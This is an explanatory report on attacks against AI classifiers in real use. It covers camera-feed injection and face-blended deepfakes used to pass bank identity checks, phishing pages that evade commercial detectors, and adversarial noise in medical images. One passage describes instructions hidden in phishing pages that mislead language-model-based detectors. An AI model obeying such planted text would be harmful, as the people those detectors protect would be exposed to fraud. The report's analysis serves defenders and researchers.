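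The group used feed injection, which means sending a video directly to the identity check rather than showing it to a camera. One suspect explained that they used a special phone on which the camera did not start during the check, so the system received the prepared video instead. "The system accepted that I was in front of the camera," the suspect said. This allowed the group's shell company to issue invoices through the official tax platform. The Chinese tax authority uses these invoices to track payments, so a false one is worth money to a buyer who needs proof of a purchase that never happened.

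Fraudsters could buy face photographs cheaply. *谁在出卖我们的人脸信息？* (Who is selling our facial information?), a Xinhua news agency report by Yan, Yan and Chen (2020), described one seller who had 20,000 sets of face photographs at a fixed price of half a yuan each. Other sellers offered software and lessons for animating photographs. Services that got past a face check for the customer cost between 30 and 250 yuan, or about $5 to $38, according to Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China*.

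In January 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou district announced that they were prosecuting two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, and said the pair had been operating since 2018. Later that year the prosecutors gave more detail at a press conference, which Yuan (2021) covered for a Shanghai newspaper. Investigators had found the face forgery while working on a very large invoice fraud. The pair had also used the same method to help other people get past face checks in apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. The court convicted them of infringing citizens' personal information.

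According to Yuan, the videos enabled "the people issuing false invoices," which suggests that the forgers sold their services to the invoice fraudsters. The *South China Morning Post* describes a single criminal group that forged the videos and issued the invoices. The difference affects how much the two defendants could have earned.

### What the 500 million yuan measures

Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou*, a report of a press briefing by Hongkou prosecutors, states that two people were jailed for forging facial identification to issue "false invoices totaling more than 500 million yuan". Zhu reports fines of up to 70,000 yuan but not the length of the jail terms. The *South China Morning Post* also writes that the invoices "were valued at 500 million yuan (US$76.2 million)". The figure comes from the prosecutors and refers to the amounts written on the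 invoices.

The figure was the value of the invoices, and prosecutors had not described it as the criminals' income or as a loss, but later accounts did both. Biometric Update, summarising the newspaper's story, wrote that the pair "allegedly netted 500 million yuan". MITRE then included the case in its *ATLAS* catalogue. The text is preserved in a public database of AI failures as AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), which credits a team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group and describes the two as "able to fraudulently collect $77 million". In a leaflet promoting the catalogue, MITRE (2023) reported the same figure as "losses of over $77 million".

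In an invented example, a company pays a shell firm 2,000 yuan for an invoice that records 100,000 yuan of consulting work nobody did. The company enters the 100,000 yuan as a cost, which lowers its taxable profit by that amount and saves it 25,000 yuan in tax at China's standard company rate of 25%.

| | One invoice | The same proportions for 500 million yuan |
|---|---|---|
| Value written on the invoice | 100,000 yuan | 500 million yuan |
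| Seller's income | 2,000 yuan | 10 million yuan |
| Tax the state loses | 25,000 yuan | 125 million yuan |

The 2% fee is a guess, and nobody has published what the Shanghai sellers charged. The tax figure is an upper limit on company tax, since some buyers would have made no profit or paid a lower rate.

Buyers can also use some false invoices to claim back value-added tax. *Chinese Police Crack Country’s First Case of Issuing Fake Invoices Through Hacking* (Chen, 2023) describes an unrelated case in which a gang sold invoices to oil firms for this purpose. But Yuan says the Shanghai invoices were "ordinary" ones, which in China generally do not let the buyer reclaim the tax, so their main use would have been to document false expenses.

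A 2017 interpretation by China's highest court and prosecutors' office generally sets the fine for infringing personal information at one to five times the illegal gain. If the Hongkou court followed it, the defendant with the largest fine made between 14,000 and 70,000 yuan from that offence. That amount also fits someone who sold face videos much better than someone who collected $77 million, but it doesn't show how much the invoice sellers earned.

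### Showing a fake to the camera, or replacing the camera

The Shanghai videos would probably have failed more often if the group had played them on a second screen in front of an ordinary phone. The camera would have recorded the screen's glare, edges and perhaps flicker, which a liveness check can look for. A video that software feeds directly into the check has none of these flaws.

In a presentation attack, someone holds up a printed photo, wears a mask or plays a video in front of a real camera. In an injection attack, software supplies the images instead of a camera. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, explains that fraudsters may use software that imitates a camera, run the app on a simulated phone, or send doctored images straight to the provider's servers. Haider works for a company that sells identity checks, but the distinction between presentation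 and injection attacks is standard in the field.

Different standards cover the two. ISO/IEC 30107-3, an international standard, sets out how to test whether a system detects presentation attacks. Testers show it many fakes and many real people, and calculate two error rates:

- attack error rate = fakes accepted as real people / all fakes shown
- genuine error rate = real people rejected as fakes / all real people shown

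Testers measure how often a fraud detector accepts fake faces (false negatives) and how often it rejects real ones (false positives). They calculate the first rate separately for each kind of fake, because a system that stops every printed photo may still accept masks.

CEN/TS 18099, a European technical specification published in late 2024, provides the framework for testing injection attacks but leaves presentation attacks to the ISO series. Haider points out that passing a test for one type of attack does not establish protection against the other. A system could stop every mask and photo in an ISO test and still accept the Shanghai videos. The Shanghai group started six years before the European specification existed, so the system's makers could not have used it at the time.

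Even a good result has to be read with the number of attempts in mind. Suppose a system accepts only 1% of fakes, and a fraudster tries 38 times with equally good ones. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32,

or about one in three. A system that blocks the device or the phone number after a few failures gives the fraudster far fewer chances.

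Independent testing for injection is not yet universal. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies sign-in technology, addresses injection in its requirements for face verification, but Haider notes that its published requirements do not mandate such attacks by independent laboratories. Mobile ID World's *MITRE ATLAS Adds iProov Camera-Injection Scenario Targeting Mobile KYC* reports that MITRE has added another injection case to its catalogue, an exercise by iProov, a company that sells face verification. iProov's own staff carried out the attack, so the exercise shows that the method works but is not further evidence of crime.

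### Accounts at ABN AMRO

The Dutch bank ABN AMRO lets people open an account on their phones with a selfie and a scan of an identity document. In June 2026 the Amsterdam district court sentenced a 34-year-old man to two and a half years in prison, with six months suspended, for opening 47 accounts in other people's names.

Security.NL's *Man krijgt celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (Man gets prison sentence for defrauding ABN Amro using deepfakes) reports three methods that the court described. In the first, the selfie was a blend of the man's own face and the face on the document. In the second, he put another photo of the victim on the document, from social media or an earlier data leak. In the third, he changed the photo on the document into a blend of the victim's face and his own.

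The arithmetic of the face match shows why blending works. Suppose *a* and *b* are the lists of numbers for two unrelated people, with a similarity of 0. A face exactly halfway between them has the list

*m* = (*a* + *b*) / √2,

and its similarity to each of the two is 1/√2, or about 0.71. With a threshold of 0.4, say, the original faces do not match each other but the blend matches both. Blending two pictures is not quite the same as averaging their numbers, so real blends tend to score lower, but they have a wide margin to lose.

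A blended photo on the document is particularly hard for the bank to catch because the fraudster can take an ordinary selfie. The liveness check will correctly find a living person in front of a real camera, and testing the selfie for presentation or injection attacks would not help. The bank would have to detect the change to the document, for example by reading the original photo from a passport's chip, which carries the issuing state's digital signature.

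It is less clear how the images reached the bank's system. The prosecutors said the man had "injected" false biometric data and used false videos, according to Security.NL's *OM eist celstraf voor omzeilen van ID-scan en verificatiemethodes van bank* (Prosecutors demand prison for bypassing a bank's ID scan and verification methods). The prosecutors did not publish the technical evidence, so "injected" may refer to feed injection or to uploading altered pictures.

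The scheme came to light because the bank had opened an account for which the passport showed a woman and the selfie showed a man. The software had accepted them as a match, presumably because the selfie contained enough of the woman's features. The bank received what prosecutors called an internal signal in May 2025, began an investigation and went to the police, who arrested the man that December. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, a blog post by a company that sells security training, states that a human reviewer spotted the mismatch. The prosecutors' version is compatible with that but does not confirm it.

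The man got some of the identity documents by advertising a flat in Amsterdam on a second-hand marketplace and asking would-be tenants for a copy of their ID. In court he denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself for a job making AI videos for TikTok, and that somebody else had controlled his computer remotely (Dutch News, *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, 2026). He also claimed to have downloaded the files on his phone only after 28 September 2025.

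In response, the court postponed its verdict and gave prosecutors up to three months to find out when and how the files had reached the phone, according to Security.NL's *Rechtbank wil extra onderzoek naar oplichting van bank met deepfake-technologie* (Court wants extra investigation into defrauding of bank with deepfake technology). Investigators had found 39 identity documents on the phone, along with email addresses from the account applications and a conversation about opening accounts under another person's identity. The defendant had also asked ChatGPT how to get round banks' identity checks.

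The submitted pictures also served as evidence. The judge noted that the face shape, hairstyle and beard matched the defendant's, and that investigators had recognised places in the background where he had stayed in Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands. This was possible because the bank keeps the images. According to ABN AMRO's *about identification* page, it stores the ID scan for up to seven years after a customer leaves and also keeps the selfie on file. Kifid (2025), the Dutch complaints body for financial services, rejected one customer's complaint that the scan and selfie invaded their privacy.

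In a similar case in Hong Kong, police arrested eight people in April 2025 over 44 account applications made with blended faces and 21 stolen identity cards. About 30 of the applications succeeded, or roughly two in three, according to Brightside. Such figures are rare, and this one comes from a single ring that investigators caught, so it is not a reliable guide to the rate at other banks.

### A live face swap in Murcia

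A fraudster who uses a prepared video must know in advance what the check will ask for. A man whose arrest Spanish police announced in August 2026 avoided this problem by altering his face live. He appeared on video calls with a company that issues electronic certificates, which people in Spain use to sign documents and prove their identity online. He held up a forged identity card while software changed his face to match the photo on it, according to Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* (Arrested after his AI face mask failed). Because he was on the call himself, he could respond to whatever the company asked.

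The police count 38 attempts using the identities of more than 30 real people, so he used most of the identities only once. He wanted to obtain digital signatures for later frauds. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) notes that the police have not said how many attempts succeeded.

The investigation began when the company reported a string of suspicious requests. During one call the software lagged, and the company's security staff saw the man's real face for about a second, which gave the police a face to look for. The police also followed his emails and payments, which led them to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices, most of them registered under stolen identities and bought from shops in Murcia. The man faces a charge of falsifying official documents, and no court has yet ruled on it.

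He combined both kinds of attack. He placed a physical forged card in front of a webcam and used coloured lights to imitate the reflections of a real card's security features. The altered face must have come from software between the webcam and the call, so Biometric Update argues in *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* that injection detection could have protected the company. Neither news report explains how much of the check was automatic, so the case may be better evidence that a live face swap can deceive staff than that it can deceive a classifier.

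### Resetting payment passwords in Changsha

In the Chinese city of Changsha, a university student bought a program that generated photos and videos able to pass one bank payment platform's face check, and used it to reset the payment passwords on victims' existing accounts. According to Asia Economy's *Stole 10 Million Won with a Single Photo*, which cites the state broadcaster CCTV, the court sentenced him to one year and ten months in prison and fined him 3,000 yuan. The court took into account that he had confessed and tried to compensate the victims.

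The platform required an authentication code as well as a face check. Accomplices posed as customer service staff for video or gaming platforms and offered to cancel an automatic payment or give away in-game items. They persuaded victims to install an app that let the fraudsters control the phone remotely. The student then had the victims' names, ID numbers, photos and codes, and only had to pass the face check. The judge, Lan Yi, confirmed that the student had used both the generated faces and the codes to reset the passwords.

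Two independent checks should be harder to beat than one, but the remote-control app gave the group access to the codes, so only the face check was left to stop the theft. Asia Economy doesn't report how the scheme was discovered. Victims could have noticed money missing from their accounts, whereas people in the Dutch case had no reason to look for accounts they had never opened.

### What FinCEN tells banks to look for

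In November 2024 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the US Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity, issued an alert on fraud that uses deepfake media. Its warning signs include a customer using third-party webcam software during a live check, a location or device that does not fit the identity documents, a photo that looks much older or younger than the stated date of birth, and documents that contradict one another. Other signs are a customer asking to switch to another means of communication because of technical glitches, and a burst of rapid transactions after the account opens.

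Several of these red flags would have been useful in the European cases. In Murcia the man used software to alter his video and hid his location behind a VPN, a service that routes a connection through another computer. In Amsterdam, comparing the sex recorded on the passport with the face in the selfie should have stopped at least one application. But honest people also use VPNs, travel, and run webcam software that blurs their background. Haider notes that FinCEN warns that a single red flag is not proof of wrongdoing.

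Most of the signs are outside the face, in session and device data that organisations do not always keep with the decision. Haider considers it unfair and unreliable to ask staff to recognise a deepfake by eye, and suggests that they check where the video came from or telephone the applicant on a number the applicant did not supply. The Murcia suspect had hundreds of phone lines, so a call to a number he had supplied would have reached him.

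Haider also recommends low limits on new accounts and a further check before the first large withdrawal. These measures reduce what a fraudster can do with the account before someone notices, though they don't stop a fake face from passing the identity check.

### Documented losses and vendors' estimates

The court cases document small sums, apart from the Shanghai invoices.

| Case | Published figure | What it measures |
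|---|---|---|
| Shanghai | More than 500 million yuan | Amounts written on the false invoices |
| ABN AMRO | Just over €13,000 | Compensation the court ordered the man to pay the bank |
| Changsha | More than 50,000 yuan, about $7,000 | Money stolen from victims' bank cards in four months |
| Murcia | None | Police have reported attempts but no loss |

The ABN AMRO figure was €6,240 when prosecutors presented the case in March 2026, and had about doubled by the verdict. This is less than €300 per account. It leaves out most of the harm, because criminals used the accounts for bank helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and persuades them to transfer money. The judge recognised that several people had lost money this way, but the published reports give no total. The people whose names were on the accounts were also victims of identity fraud, and that harm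 is hard to measure in euros.

Estimates from companies that sell security services are much higher. *Fraudes con IA*, a set of slides from Banco de España, Spain's central bank, cites a security company's blog for an average loss of $500,000 per deepfake incident and a 3,000% increase in fraud in 2023. That average is about 70 times the total in the Changsha case. It may be accurate for some set of incidents, but the slides don't define one. Deepfake fraud also includes calls in which a fake boss tells an employee to transfer company money. These calls involve no identity check, and a few large thefts of this kind would raise the average a great deal.

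Interpol found that AI played a part in 55% of reported cybercrimes in Africa in 2025, according to Biometric Update. That figure is not a vendor estimate, but it covers far more than fake faces and does not measure the losses they cause. The same article cites a survey in which 12% of US fraud victims in 2025 noticed a deepfake or some other use of AI. Victims can only report what they notice, and someone whose face was used to open an account at an unfamiliar bank may have noticed nothing.

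Brightside cites vendors' claims that deepfakes make up about one in five attempts at biometric fraud. That figure covers only the attempts the vendors detected, so it is of little use for estimating how many fakes passed. FinCEN's alert could eventually lead to better numbers. In it, the agency asks US banks to include the reference "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in their reports of suspected cases, which lets investigators group the reports. These reports will also miss any fakes that nobody suspected.

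## Phishing pages that pass commercial detectors

Fraudsters need people's details to steal from their cards or take over their accounts. Many get them by phishing, which means luring people to a copy of a bank's or shop's website, where they type in a password or card number. Security companies use classifiers to block these pages, and criminals try to evade the classifiers every day. Researchers therefore have a record of what real attackers do, which the payment studies lacked.

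The best-known study of these attacks is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues at universities and companies including Meta and Norton. A gradient shows which change to an input would move a model's score fastest, and many published attacks depend on calculating it. The researchers think criminals can succeed without doing so.

### Two thresholds and a queue

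*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes the detector of a security company, called Sigma in the paper. The detector compares each page with stored pages of well-known brands and computes a confidence score *C* for the closest match. If *C* is high, it treats the page as an imitation of that brand. If *C* is low, it accepts the page, because a page that resembles no known brand is probably an unfamiliar website. If *C* falls in between, the page joins a queue for a human analyst, and users can still open it.

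A fraudster needs a page that looks like PayPal to a customer but not to the detection software. Companies set a high threshold for showing warnings because users dislike seeing them on legitimate sites, so many phishing pages get through.

### One hundred pages from July 2022

Apruzzese and colleagues searched the usage logs of a commercial detector that works in much the same way, looking only at the 40 web domains that phishers imitated most. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs and marked 9,174 as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of the screenshots, stopping when they had found 100 possible adversarial inputs. Most of the rest were uncertain for other reasons, such as a new logo or a changing background.

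Draganovic and colleagues write of a company with over 9,000 "evasions" in one month, apparently the same figure. But that figure counts everything the detector was unsure about, and only about one in 46 of the screenshots examined looked like deliberate evasion.

The researchers then recorded which tactics the 100 pages used. The counts add up to 147 because some pages used several.

| Tactic | Pages |
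|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropped images | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Several overlapping forms or images | 10 |
| Patterned background | 8 |
| Disguised login words, such as "Passwrd" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

Blurring, cropping, stretching and masking images interferes with software that reads text from them, and spammers and phishers have used such tricks for decades. Six pages had neither a logo nor a company name. To do any of this, an attacker only has to guess that the detector looks for logos and names.

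### Why cheap tricks may be enough

A phisher who runs a business will pay for a better method only if it earns more than it costs. Suppose simple tricks get a share *q* of pages past the detector, and an algorithmic attack gets a larger share *r*. If *V* is the income from each page that passes and *K* is the extra cost of the attack, it pays over *n* pages only when

*n* × (*r* − *q*) × *V* > *K*.

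In an invented example, the attack raises the share of phishing pages that pass the detector from 30% to 50%, each passing page earns €50, and the attack costs an extra €20,000. The attack then adds an average of €10 per page, so the phisher needs more than 2,000 pages to profit from it.

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that the extra effort is high because attackers can rarely observe the target model. To test a page against the commercial detector, a phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the page and wait to see whether it reached a blocklist. They quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, according to whom the optimisation takes little effort compared with the engineering. An attacker needs a tool that produces many varied attacks that share no feature the defender could block.

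Fooling the content classifier may also gain an attacker little, because it is only one obstacle. Facebook's spam defence, for example, checks whether software is performing the action, whether the account is legitimate, whether the account behaves like a normal user's, and only then whether the content breaks the rules. A blocked spammer does not learn which of these four layers was responsible, and the same post may get different responses on different days.

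Most research on attacks against AI classifiers has studied situations unlike phishing against commercial detectors. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. They found that 63% used images and only 20% experimented on a system in real use.

### What two contests add

In a 2021 contest, the organisers gave competitors ten phishing pages to alter without changing how they looked. Seven detectors scored each version, and a score below 0.1 counted as an evasion. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors.

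| Place | Queries to the detectors | Day of last submission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 |

The winners' attack made the most efficient use of queries, but they were two specialists from the security company Kaspersky and finished on the last day. The person in third place worked alone and finished a month earlier. The fourth team probably automated its attack and spent little human effort on it. A criminal who could query a detector freely might prefer that approach.

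The contest is limited evidence of what criminals do. Its ranking rewarded teams for using few queries, which discouraged them from training a surrogate model. The winners said they had considered training one but decided against it when they saw how few queries a rival had needed. The detectors also returned exact scores, which commercial products seldom give phishers.

In a 2020 malware contest, the winning attackers got all 50 of their samples past every detector by embedding each one in another program, a simple method that used no gradients. The detector that won the defence part of the contest stopped 77% of all the malware submitted and included a layer to counter attackers who query it repeatedly.

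Low-effort attacks on phishing detectors sometimes achieve little. *SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) tested 12 evasion attacks, and the realistic ones reduced detector performance by 3% to 10%. The most realistic attacks did not affect some detectors. A phisher with thousands of pages might still find a gain of a few per cent worthwhile because the attacks take so little effort.

### Recognising an algorithmic attack

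Apruzzese and colleagues say they cannot be certain that no criminal used gradients, because the only sure way to find out would be to ask the attacker. A blurred logo could come from a careless copy, an old trick or an optimisation program. The researchers judged screenshots by eye, so they could have missed algorithmic changes too small for people to see. They also searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning", but victims can report such an attack only if they recognise it.

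Later papers repeat the claim more often than they test it. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites Apruzzese and colleagues as saying there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients, and adds that outsiders cannot normally query intrusion detectors. *PhishLang* (2024) argues that realistic attackers prefer general tricks that work on many detectors over attacks on one model.

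Both arguments are reasonable, but an attacker can be systematic without calculating a gradient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. A program that submits a thousand variants and keeps the lowest-scoring one is still an algorithmic attack, so the absence of gradients does not rule one out.

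*Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested seven detectors with publicly available code. Logos altered by an algorithm to fool one detector could also fool another. A phisher could therefore practise on a public detector without access to the targeted one, though transfer between these models does not prove that the pages would pass a commercial product with several layers of detection.

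### The pages nobody catches

The 100 pages came from the middle of the score range. A more effective attack would have pushed the score below the lower threshold, and the detector would have accepted the page without sending it to an analyst. The sample therefore overrepresents attacks that only partly succeeded.

In an invented example, criminals make 1,000 phishing pages with simple tricks and 1,000 with an algorithm. Of the simple pages, 300 end up in the review queue. The algorithm is better at lowering the detector's scores, so only 50 of its pages end up there, and the detector accepts the other 950. An analyst who looked only at the queue would find six simple pages for every algorithmic one, although criminals made the same number of each. The decision log would list the 950 accepted pages as harmless, because it has no record that they were phishing.

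The sample is also small. Even if the researchers judged all 100 pages correctly, finding no algorithmic attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% in the part of the queue they sampled.

Ji and colleagues avoid part of this problem because their pages did not come from one detector's queue. They started with 15.7 million web addresses that security companies, banks and internet providers had reported to an industry group between July 2021 and July 2023. Many of the sites had already disappeared, and after the team cleaned the data and limited near-identical pages, 451,514 phishing sites remained. The detectors did notably worse on these than on the curated data in their original papers. One caught 78% of the phishing sites but wrongly flagged 93% of legitimate ones.

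The researchers then examined 6,000 failures by hand. Simple changes, such as removing the logo or changing its colour, were among the main causes. This supports Apruzzese and colleagues' argument with a far larger sample. Other pages had removed the login form that some detectors look for, or carried logos that the models treated as similar to harmless ones. Either an algorithm or a designer with no knowledge of the model could produce such a logo.

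In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding the missing cases by studying messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months and were known only because recipients had reported them. Their method still misses messages that fool both the software and the recipient, and all of these studies can count a phishing page only if somebody notices it.

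### An email filter copied from its own scores

Attackers sometimes get more access than a system's designers intended. In 2019 researchers showed this with Proofpoint's email filter, which wrote its scores into the headers, the technical lines that travel with a message. According to NIST's entry for the flaw, *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an attacker could collect these scores, build a "copy-cat" model and use what they learned from it to write emails that score well.

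The copy is a surrogate model, like the one in the Sony researchers' test on a live fraud detector, and learns from emails paired with their scores. Senders would not normally see headers added at the recipient's end, but some mail systems included them when returning undeliverable messages.

In its *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020), Proofpoint rated the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. It said the exposed number was an interim score that the product did not use directly to block spam. Most customers also had a newer scoring engine that adapted to each recipient in real time, and the company updated its spam rules every five minutes. Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses before their systems could return it, and said they could also remove the scores from the headers.

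Proofpoint had an interest in playing down the flaw, but its points about layers and frequent updates match what Apruzzese and colleagues describe at Facebook. The official entry describes what an attacker could do but does not report that criminals did it. The case still shows that an outsider can sometimes copy part of a commercial classifier without breaking into the company.

### Detectors that use language models

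Some newer detectors ask a multimodal language model, which can read both text and pictures, whether a page is phishing. *From ML to LLM* (Kulkarni, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) compares one of these with three older detectors built specially for phishing. The team's program, PhishOracle, makes test pages by adding typical phishing features to legitimate pages. The older detectors caught far fewer of these pages than they did in ordinary tests. The one based on a language model performed better, though it still missed some pages. This may be because a general model can recognise a brand from the whole page and does not depend on matching one logo.

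But language models can also be fooled by prompt injection. A phisher controls everything on the page, including text that visitors never notice but the model reads. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) hid instructions in phishing sites in many ways and found that even state-of-the-art models were vulnerable, both in controlled tests and on real phishing sites. A hidden sentence is easy to write and needs no gradient or surrogate model, which fits the view that real attackers choose easy methods.

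AI tools that write code could also make the algorithmic methods cheaper, since Berlin argued that the expensive part was engineering rather than optimisation. If *K* in the earlier example fell from €20,000 to €500, the attack would pay off after 50 pages instead of 2,000. The phisher would still need a way to learn which pages pass. Apruzzese and colleagues collected their pages in July 2022, before such tools were common, so their data are weak evidence of how phishers work now.

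### From a passed page to a loss

A phishing page that passes the detector still fails if visitors recognise it as fake. Draganovic and colleagues therefore showed 126 people 18 phishing pages that had got past Sigma's upper threshold, mixed with two genuine ones. They did not mention phishing. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each screenshot showed a webpage of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4, and the first five about 4.5. People who described themselves as keen on IT were as trusting as others at the start but more sceptical later.

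The researchers chose these 18 pages from hundreds and put the most convincing ones first. They thought most of the pages Sigma supplied were poor enough to make most people suspicious. The wording may also have raised the ratings, since someone could agree that a crude imitation of Netflix shows "a webpage of a popular brand". A Netflix page that the researchers called very easy to spot still averaged about 2.8 among men and 3.3 among women. Nobody had to type in a password, so the study measured how much people trusted a picture of a page, not how much money they would lose.

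The FBI's *Internet Crime Report* for 2024 lists 193,407 complaints of phishing and spoofing (faking the identity of a sender or website), with reported losses of about $70 million, or roughly $360 per complaint. The total probably leaves out much of the harm, because many victims never complain, and a theft made later with a stolen password may appear under another type of crime. It also includes phishing that no classifier examined, so it does not measure the losses from evading classifiers.

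## Altered medical images and wrong diagnoses

An altered medical image may have to get past a doctor as well as a classifier. Researchers have altered images in two ways. In one, they add noise too faint to see, which changes the classifier's answer although the picture still shows the same tissue. In the other, they redraw part of the picture so that a tumour appears or disappears, which can mislead both the doctor and the software.

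### The 2018 experiments

Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018) reported the best-known tests of invisible noise in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*. They trained three classifiers on public images: one to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye; one to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays; and one to detect melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in close-up photographs of moles. Like most successful medical classifiers at the time, all three started from a standard network already trained to recognise everyday objects.

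A network learns by measuring its error on labelled images and adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, in whatever direction makes the error smaller. The attacker does the reverse. They keep the weights fixed, calculate how the error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and adjust the pixels so that the error grows. One round of this is

*x*′ = *x* + *a* × sign(∇*L*(*x*, *y*)),

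where *L*(*x*, *y*) is the model's error on an image *x* with the true label *y*, ∇*L* is the rate at which that error rises with the brightness of each pixel, "sign" reduces each rate to +1 or −1, and *a* is a small step. The attacker repeats the calculation and keeps every pixel within a tiny distance of its original value.

Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. Suppose a picture consists of 150,000 numbers, and the largest permitted change to any one of them moves the model's internal score by only 0.0001. A mole that the model considers 99% likely to be benign has an internal score of about −4.6 (the natural logarithm of the odds of cancer). Changing every number in the harmful direction adds

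150,000 × 0.0001 = 15,

which raises the score to 10.4, or a probability of cancer above 99.99%. Random noise of the same strength would push about half the numbers the wrong way, so most of its effect would cancel out. It would typically move the score by √150,000 × 0.0001, or about 0.04. Real networks are less regular than this, but the arithmetic explains why a calculated change can reverse a confident diagnosis when ordinary noise from a camera almost never does.

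The table gives the accuracy Finlayson and colleagues measured. The attacker in the last column did not have the model and computed the changes on a separately trained model of the same design.

| Images | Unaltered | Attacker knows the model | Attacker uses a surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eye photographs | 91.0% | 0% | 0.01% |
| Chest X-rays | 94.9% | 0% | 15.1% |
| Skin lesions | 87.6% | 0% | 37.9% |

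An accuracy of 0% is much worse than guessing, because the model gave the wrong answer the attacker chose for every image. The attack still worked on most images without access to the model, but the surrogate had the same design as the model, which helps attacks transfer. Few altered frauds transferred in the Milan bank tests, where the two models had different designs. Medical classifiers may be more exposed to transferred attacks than bank detectors, because their developers choose from a few common designs and often publish which one they used.

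The altered images also made the models more confident. When the attacker knew the model, the model's average confidence was 100% in all three tests, compared with 90% to 96% on unaltered images. A clinic that sent only low-confidence cases to a doctor would therefore send none of these altered images.

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) describes a classifier that labelled a photograph of a mole benign with more than 99% confidence. After the researchers added adversarial noise to the photograph, the classifier labelled the mole malignant with 100% confidence, though the two photographs look identical.

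### Patches and camera angles

The 2018 team also tried visible patches, each computed to work on any image of a given kind. When the researchers had knowledge of the model, the patches cut accuracy to below 1% on all three tasks. When they used a surrogate model instead, accuracy was between 1.4% and 9.7%. As a control, they pasted in patches from the genuine images that the model scored highest for the wrong diagnosis. Accuracy stayed between 67.5% and 92.1%, so the computed patches did more than hide diagnostic features.

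A doctor looking at the photograph would notice the patch. But someone could attach it to the camera lens, and then no unaltered image would exist for an investigator to compare with the altered one.

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out that rotating a picture by a carefully chosen amount can change a classifier's output. A dermatologist may hold the camera at any angle, so it would be hard to prove that one who chose the angle to change the output had done anything wrong.

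### What radiologists notice in altered mammograms

The 2018 researchers relied on their own judgment that nobody could see the noise. Even invisible noise may not deceive a hospital. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, argue that a radiologist who also reads the image may easily catch this kind of attack, because the software's answer contradicts what the picture shows. They therefore tested an attack that is harder to catch, in which the visible tissue changes too.

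One study used 4,346 mammograms (breast X-rays) from 1,284 women at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, 366 of whom had cancer confirmed by biopsy. The researchers trained a classifier on most of the images, then used a generative network to add cancerous-looking tissue to healthy mammograms and remove it from cancerous ones. The classifier was right about 363 of the 438 unaltered test images. The alterations reversed its answer for 251 of those 363, or 69.1%.

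Altering images to hide cancer fooled the classifier in 42 of 44 cases (95.5%), while altering them to add cancer fooled it in only 209 of 319 (65.5%). The classifier had detected just 59.5% of the cancers in the unaltered images, so it was probably already biased toward classifying images as healthy. It had often interpreted the altered image correctly, but the image itself was false, like an invented salary on a loan application.

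Five radiologists specialising in breast imaging then looked at 436 images, half of them altered, and marked each as real, not real or unsure. They were not asked for a diagnosis. After that, they trained by studying 100 altered images beside the originals, and judged 440 new images.

| Radiologist's experience | Altered images spotted before training | After training | Genuine images recognised before training | After training |
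|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

On a simple average, the training raised the share of altered images spotted from 46% to 49% but lowered the share of genuine images recognised from 83% to 78%. Long experience did not help much, and the two radiologists who spent the most time on the images were less accurate overall than the other three.

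The radiologists had been told that some images might be fake, and half of the images were altered. Hardly any would be in a hospital. The best reader in the study spotted 71% of the altered images and wrongly flagged 6% of the genuine ones. If one image in 10,000 were altered, that reader would raise about 850 false alarms for each altered image found. Asking radiologists to look out for fakes is therefore unlikely to work as a routine check, though it may help when there is another reason for suspicion.

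### Lung tumours added to and removed from CT scans

In an earlier Israeli study, the doctors did not know that some of the scans were fake. *CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) describes software that cuts a small block out of a three-dimensional CT scan and fills it with generated tissue that matches the surroundings. One version adds lung tumours and another removes them. Both learned from free public scans.

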